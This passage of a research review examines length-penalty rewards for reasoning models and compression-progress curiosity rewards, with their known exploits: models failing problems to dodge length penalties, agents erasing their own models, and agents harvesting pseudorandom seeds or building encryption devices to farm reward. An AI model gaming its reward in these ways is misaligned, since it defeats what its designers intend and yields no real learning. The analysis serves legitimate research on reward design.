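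They explain that failing a problem avoids the length penalty. Their formula never gives a wrong answer more reward than a correct one, so the incentive must come from how GRPO compares attempts at the same problem. When all the attempts are correct, training discourages the longest ones, but when all are wrong, they all earn zero and training discourages none of them. Their remedy was to stop training with the length penalty early and then train for accuracy alone. In one model, this recovered the lost accuracy and left answers 10% shorter than at the start.

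*HMPO* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the reward for brevity by 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Across three models, answers became 19% to 46% shorter, while average accuracy fell by at most 0.7 points. An earlier method shortened one model's answers by 97%, but the model's accuracy dropped from 83% to 10%. Under HMPO, only correct answers shorter than the median correct answer get any reward. If a model solves a hard problem once in ten attempts, that one correct answer is itself the median, so it gets no reward. Training reached its best results after only 16 to 24 steps, so the experiment doesn't show that the reward would keep working over long training.

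### Fixing the judge, the tools and the questions

An agentic code length requires the same judge for every system. Researchers can estimate the judge's error rate by giving it stories with a changed ending or a missing event. They can check the final results with a second judge not used in the search or the training.

The tools and documents also have to be fixed before anyone writes the test items, and anything built for the test should count as part of the message. Wang and colleagues recommend closed test environments, search records that others can inspect, and private or newly generated questions. The budget has to include the length and running time of both agents' programs. Qin and Zhang include such limits in their definition of the best achievable score, but they don't count the programs in their experiments.

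If questions are used to score a compression, the compressor must not see them. The answers to ten yes-or-no questions known in advance fit in ten bits, however long the document is. Hiding the questions isn't enough if they are all about names and numbers, because the compressor could still score well by listing likely answers. If "Ann paid Bob £40" becomes "Ann, Bob, £40", a reader can still answer how much someone paid, but not who paid whom. The hidden questions therefore need to cover relations and causes as well as isolated facts.

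## Rewarding agents for compression progress

Researchers chose the stories, logs and questions in the experiments on agents and summaries, but an agent that explores a game, a building or the web chooses much of its own data and needs a way to decide what to look at. In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber (2008) proposed rewarding such an agent whenever it finds a shorter description of its past experience. Compression progress is the fall in the code length of stored experience when the agent's model improves. The agent earns nothing for a short code that doesn't get shorter.

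Schmidhuber's standard example is physics. Newton's law of gravity shortens the record of many falling objects, and Einstein's general relativity shortens it further by explaining small deviations from Newton's predictions. Schmidhuber argues that an agent rewarded for compression progress would look for such regularities even when its task rarely gives it reward. He assumes that a better explanation of the past can only help the agent in the future, and sets aside the possibility that curiosity does harm.

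### The reward for one update

The agent stores all its actions and observations in an archive. One program keeps searching for shorter descriptions of the archive, and another learns which actions lead to the most progress. Looks (2010), in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, writes the reward for the step from time t to t + 1 as

reward = C(p(t), h(t+1)) - C(p(t+1), h(t+1))

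where p(t) is the old model, p(t+1) is the new one, and h(t+1) is the archive including the latest observations. C(p, h) is the number of bits needed to describe the archive with a given model. In the full version it includes the bits for the model itself.

Both terms in the formula use the same archive. If the formula compared yesterday's archive with today's longer one, 1,000 new random bits would bring a penalty of about 1,000 bits, and the agent would do best to stop observing.

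Suppose the agent starts with a 10-bit model that treats every binary digit as a coin toss, and the model "0 and 1 alternate, starting with 0" takes 30 bits. The agent updates its model after every 1,000 digits.

| Archive | Bits with old model | Bits with new model | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 alternating digits | 1,010 | 30 | 980 |
| The same, plus 1,000 more | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 1,000 random digits instead | 1,010 | 1,010 | 0 |

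The agent is rewarded once for the alternating digits, when it discovers the rule, and gets nothing for random digits, because almost certainly no model shortens them by more than a few bits. Schmidhuber therefore expects the agent to be bored both in a dark room, where it can already predict everything, and in front of a screen of white noise, where it can never predict anything. An agent rewarded for prediction errors would watch the screen forever. This works only if the compressed length includes the model's own bits. Otherwise the agent could memorise the 1,000 random digits and receive a reward of 1,000 bits.

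### Profiting from ignorance

Adding up the rewards over the agent's whole life gives

total reward = bits in the starting model + bits for each observation on arrival - bits for the whole archive at the end

The agent therefore gets the most reward from data that it predicts badly at first and later learns to compress. This includes scientific discoveries, but also several things that have little to do with science.

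An agent can earn more reward by starting with a worse model. In the example, an agent that knows the alternation rule from the beginning earns nothing, while one that starts with the coin-toss model earns 980 bits. If the starting model instead gave each correct digit a probability of 1/1,024, each digit would take 10 bits to encode on arrival and the reward would be 9,980 bits. All three agents end up with the same knowledge, so the total reward is a poor way to compare agents that started with different models.

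An agent that could erase its own model could gain reward in a similar way. Forgetting the alternation rule after 1,000 digits would bring a reward of -980 bits. If the agent then collected another 1,000 alternating digits before relearning the rule, it would receive 1,980 bits, for a net gain of 1,000. A designer can prevent this by keeping the learning program out of the agent's control.

### Seeds and keys

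Looks reports an objection from Steve Rayhawk that doesn't depend on such access. A pseudorandom number generator is a short program that expands a seed, a short string of random bits, into a long sequence that looks random. The agent records a long sequence from such a generator and then obtains the seed.

Suppose an agent stores a billion binary digits produced by a generator with a 128-bit seed. The archive takes a billion bits before the agent has the seed, and 128 bits plus a few thousand for the generator afterwards, so the agent gets a reward of almost a billion bits. That is about 5,000 times the 200,000 bits that Kepler's laws saved in the invented catalogue of planetary positions used earlier, although the seed predicts only the output of one generator. An agent that gets the seed before the digits can predict each one as it arrives, so it gets almost no reward for the same knowledge.

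As Looks shows, the exploit depends on how the agent measures description length and which programs it can find. If only program length counts, the agent could in principle describe the sequence without being given the seed. A short program could store about the first 128 digits, try every seed until one reproduces them, and then print the rest. This program would be about as short as one containing the seed, so obtaining the seed would barely shorten the description.

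Adding the logarithm of the running time, as Levin's measure does, changes this only slightly. Trying all the seeds takes about 2^135 steps, while printing a billion digits from a known seed takes about 2^30. Knowing the seed would therefore save roughly 105 bits, far fewer than a billion.

But no real agent can try 2^128 seeds. Until it obtains the seed, an agent has to store the sequence digit by digit, so obtaining the seed earns it the full reward. Looks points out that Schmidhuber intended the proposal for such limited agents.

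Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, raised a related objection after a talk by Schmidhuber at the 2009 Singularity Summit. He suggested that an agent with this reward would build devices that encrypt very regular strings of 1s and 0s with random keys and later reveal the keys. Like Mahoney's encrypted zeros, the encrypted strings look random to anyone without the key. The agent would never run out of discoveries, because it could always build another device.

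The formula treats these rewards the same as those for real discoveries, since in both cases a short rule explains data that had looked random. A real discovery differs because its rule also helps with other things. Looks therefore suggests weighting progress by the importance of the data, with zero weight for pseudorandom sequences and more for books or pictures of faces. This would block the obvious versions of the exploit, but someone would have to decide in advance which data matter, which the reward was supposed to make unnecessary.

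### Two buttons that look the same

Unlimited computing power would remove the seed exploit but not every problem. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, prove this with a machine that has two buttons and a hidden bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the agent presses the informative button first, the machine shows the hidden bit. If it presses the other one first, the machine shows the result of a coin toss. Either way, the machine then repeats that digit forever, whatever the agent presses.

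| Wiring | Agent presses left first | Agent presses right first |
|---|---|---|
| Left button informative | Hidden bit, repeated | Coin toss, repeated |
| Right button informative | Coin toss, repeated | Hidden bit, repeated |

In all four cases the agent sees an endless row of 0s or of 1s, each with probability 1/2. The scorer calculates the reward from only the buttons pressed and the digits shown. It uses the shortest possible descriptions, and its description language, starting model and background knowledge are the same for both wirings. Any policy, or rule for choosing actions, therefore has the same expected reward under both.

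If a policy with the highest possible expected reward presses the left button first, and the right button is the informative one, the policy is still optimal but learns nothing about the hidden bit. However long it continues, it can only guess the bit, with an even chance of being wrong. If the optimal policy presses the right button first, the same argument applies with the wiring reversed. If it chooses its first button at random, some equally good policy always presses the same button first, and the argument applies to that policy.

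The argument requires that a best policy exists. If total reward is bounded, some policy reaches the maximum in finite time, because rewards come in whole bits and each of the two possible digit sequences has probability 1/2. If total reward is unbounded, a suitable random mixture of policies has infinite expected reward, which no policy can exceed.

Viteri and colleagues claim only that, for every fixed scorer, at least one wiring has an optimal policy that learns nothing about the hidden bit. Other optimal policies may do better, and the same scorer may work well under the other wiring. The theorem doesn't cover a scorer that depends on which button is informative, and such a scorer might give different rewards. The theorem also concerns policies that maximise the reward exactly, so it doesn't predict what an agent would learn in training.

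Any reward calculated from the history alone, by a formula that ignores the wiring, has the same expected value for both wirings, whether or not it uses compression. To score the informative button higher, the scorer needs information about how observations depend on the hidden facts, and the digits on the screen don't contain it.

### A model that is only a copy

In the same appendix, Viteri and colleagues construct a case in which an agent earns endless reward by copying its archive. In this case, a model can be any string of bits, and the cost C is the length of a two-part code that uses the shortest possible program for each part.

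They design a description language in which the one-bit program 0 means "print the model", and every other program starts with a fixed number of 1s. The shortest description then uses the archive itself as the model and adds the single bit 0. When another observation arrives, the old copy is out of date, and replacing it with a new copy saves at least one bit. This happens at every update after the first, so the total reward grows forever, whichever buttons the agent presses, even though the model is only ever a copy of the archive.

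This differs from memorising random digits that the scorer doesn't count, because the scorer does count the length of the copy's shortest description. The archive's total description is close to the shortest possible at every step. The reward is flawed because it adds up tiny savings over an endless series of updates.

In a second language, the best model for every archive is the empty string. An agent that starts with any other model gets only one reward, for replacing that model with the empty string, so all its reward comes from having started with a worse model. By the invariance theorem, description lengths in the two languages differ by at most a constant, but here that constant determines the whole reward. Viteri and colleagues chose the languages to produce these effects, so the examples don't show that an ordinary compressor would behave this way.

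### Later observations and the price of effort

A reward based on new data would not pay for copying the archive. Csaky (2026), in *Artificial Agency Program*, a research plan, proposes such a reward. It compares an older and a newer version of the model on a fixed number of observations that arrived after both versions were complete:

reward = loss of the older model on later observations - loss of the newer model on the same observations

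The loss is the log-loss, so the reward is still a reduction in code length, although the model's size no longer counts. Storing a copy of the archive doesn't improve predictions of what comes next, so it brings no reward by itself.

Csaky then subtracts penalties for observing, acting, computing and storing information, so the agent has to decide whether another observation or more thinking is worth the penalty. The penalties also give it a reason to abandon subjects where progress takes a lot of resources, an effect Schmidhuber expected from the original reward.

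These changes limit the seed exploit but do not remove it. Suppose the reward uses the next 1,000 digits from a generator that is still running. A model without the seed needs 1,000 bits to encode them and a model with the seed needs almost none, so the agent earns about 1,000 bits instead of a billion. If the reward deducts 0.1 bits for each digit observed, about 900 bits remain before other deductions. The agent can then move on to another generator with a new seed. The observation deduction alone would eliminate the gain only if it reached one bit per digit, and the agent would then also ignore real regularities that save less than one bit per digit. Running a generator takes little computation, so an agent seeking compression progress with the least computation might prefer generators to physics.

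### Predicting where progress will come

Schmidhuber has continued to defend compression progress. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) compares it with other rewards for curiosity. An agent rewarded for visiting rare situations ends up visiting all situations equally often and then stops learning. Rewards for improvement on an objective depend on which objective is chosen and usually ignore the model's size, which compression progress counts.

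They accept one serious criticism, that the agent can't tell how much progress some data offers until it has done the work. So they define interestingness as the compression progress an agent can expect from further effort, and ask whether past progress predicts it.

To decide what an agent should work on next, Herrmann and Schmidhuber track the time-bounded complexity of the data as the time limit rises. The complexity stays constant until a better description comes within reach, then falls. The stagnation length measures how far the search has gone since the last fall. If the data come from random typing or randomly chosen programs, the chance of another fall roughly halves with each additional unit of stagnation, so ten more units make it about a thousand times less likely. They conclude that, other things being equal, an agent should work on whatever produced progress most recently.

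Expected compression progress depends on where the data come from. If 100 bits of the current description lie beyond the point the search has reached, the expected progress is about 2,500 times greater for the output of random programs than for randomly typed strings. If the source strongly favours fast programs, the theory predicts almost no further progress.

The theory measures effort on a scale that corresponds to impossibly long running times, so Herrmann and Schmidhuber also tested it on three very simple computing systems. In each system, they ran every program up to a certain length for at most 100,000 steps. There were about 120 million programs in one system, 34 million in another and 2.3 billion in the third. Recent progress did predict further progress, and expected progress shrank as stagnation grew. Favouring fast programs reduced expected progress less than the theory had predicted.

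This is a sensible rule for dividing effort among data the agent hasn't arranged itself, but it doesn't answer the objection about seeds and keys. An agent without the seed would make no progress on a pseudorandom sequence and would rightly give up. But an agent that knows the seed is in the next room can reasonably expect enormous progress, so by this definition the sequence is extremely interesting. The probabilities also assume that the data come from a fixed source, so they don't apply to an agent that builds its own encryption devices.

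Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) come close to this problem in *Position* when they warn that artificial data may allow some early progress and then no more. In nature, they expect there to be more regularities to find at many levels. Encrypted zeros are an extreme example of such artificial data, because the key accounts for all of the data at once.

They also discuss OMNI, a system that asks a language model which tasks people would find interesting. The model's answers could supply the weights that Looks wanted, and it would probably rate a room full of encryption devices as uninteresting. Herrmann and Schmidhuber object that a machine may learn most from different things than people do, and that current language models have no special ability to identify what they could still learn.

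### Agents that seek knowledge

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, reward an agent for changes in its beliefs instead of savings in its archive. Their agent starts with a list of possible worlds and a probability for each, and updates the probabilities after every observation. If q(w) is the probability of world w before the observation and p(w) its probability afterwards, the reward is

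sum over all worlds w of p(w) × log2 (p(w) / q(w))

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence already used to count the information in a network's weights. In the two-button problem, seeing the hidden bit changes the probabilities from 1/2 and 1/2 to 1 and 0, which earns a reward of 1 bit. The coin toss leaves them unchanged and earns nothing. Unlike the compression scorer, this agent needs to know which button is informative.

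The agent's expected total reward can't exceed its initial uncertainty about the world. If the only unknown is the 128-bit seed of a pseudorandom number generator, the agent can expect at most 128 bits of reward, however many digits the generator prints. An ideal agent would work out the seed from the early digits, so obtaining the seed later would earn it almost no further reward.

Orseau and colleagues prove that their agent doesn't treat noise as information, avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, and learns to predict the results of actions it doesn't take. These properties are attractive, but they depend on the list of possible worlds. If each new encryption key counts as an unknown fact about the world, every new device offers the agent another 128 bits of information, but it offers none if keys count as chance, like the coin toss. The designer's choice of what counts as a fact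 therefore serves partly the same purpose as Looks's weights.

Even with a good list, the total reward can fail to favour the more informative choice. Viteri and colleagues describe a machine whose alarm rings once after an unknown delay or never. At the start, the agent either inspects the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, or plays with a display of random digits and colours. If rewards count less the later they arrive, the knowledge-seeking agent inspects. If all rewards count equally, both choices have an expected total of 2 bits, because waiting forever also removes the agent's uncertainty. But after any finite wait without an alarm, an agent that didn't inspect still can't rule out a later one.

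How the reward measures a change in belief also matters. Orseau and colleagues also considered adding up the absolute changes in probability. Viteri and colleagues tested this measure on 16 equally likely worlds, each described by four bits. One action reveals all four bits at once, while another reveals three of them one at a time and never the fourth.

Learning everything at once raises one world's probability from 1/16 to 1 and lowers the other 15 to zero, for a total change of 15/16 + 15/16 = 1.875. Learning one bit rules out half the remaining worlds and doubles the probabilities of the rest, a total change of 1. Three such steps earn 3, so the agent prefers the less informative action. The Kullback–Leibler reward avoids this error by giving 4 bits for the full answer and 3 for the partial one.

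### Tests so far

Experiments have mostly used approximations of compression progress. Schmidhuber lists systems from the 1990s that rewarded prediction errors, improvements in a predictor, or changes in an agent's beliefs. Herrmann and Schmidhuber cite more recent systems that choose their training goals by expected learning progress, including one that plays Minecraft and one based on a language model. Such systems measure improvement on tasks, which is much easier to calculate than the shortest description of a lifetime's experience. Their successes therefore support the general idea more than the exact formula.

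Orseau and colleagues tested knowledge-seeking agents on toy problems. Larger systems can't list every possible world, so they use neural networks to approximate an agent's beliefs. Csaky reports no experiments but proposes one in a small grid world, where an agent would be penalized for every observation, action and step of thought.

Viteri and colleagues compared several other rewards by calculating the best three-step policies for 22 small sets of possible worlds. One of their own objectives directly scores how well an agent's history can substitute for the histories it would have had under other policies. In 18 of the 22 cases, this objective led to more informative actions than a reward based on squared changes in belief. The study didn't include compression progress, and an earlier version of the test found no advantage for their approach, so they don't claim that it is generally better.

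None of these experiments offered an agent a pseudorandom sequence and a way to obtain its seed. A direct test could give a trained agent this option alongside a physical system with an undiscovered law, then record how much time it spends on each. Testing the agent afterwards on a new physical system would show whether it had learned anything it could use elsewhere from the progress it was rewarded for.
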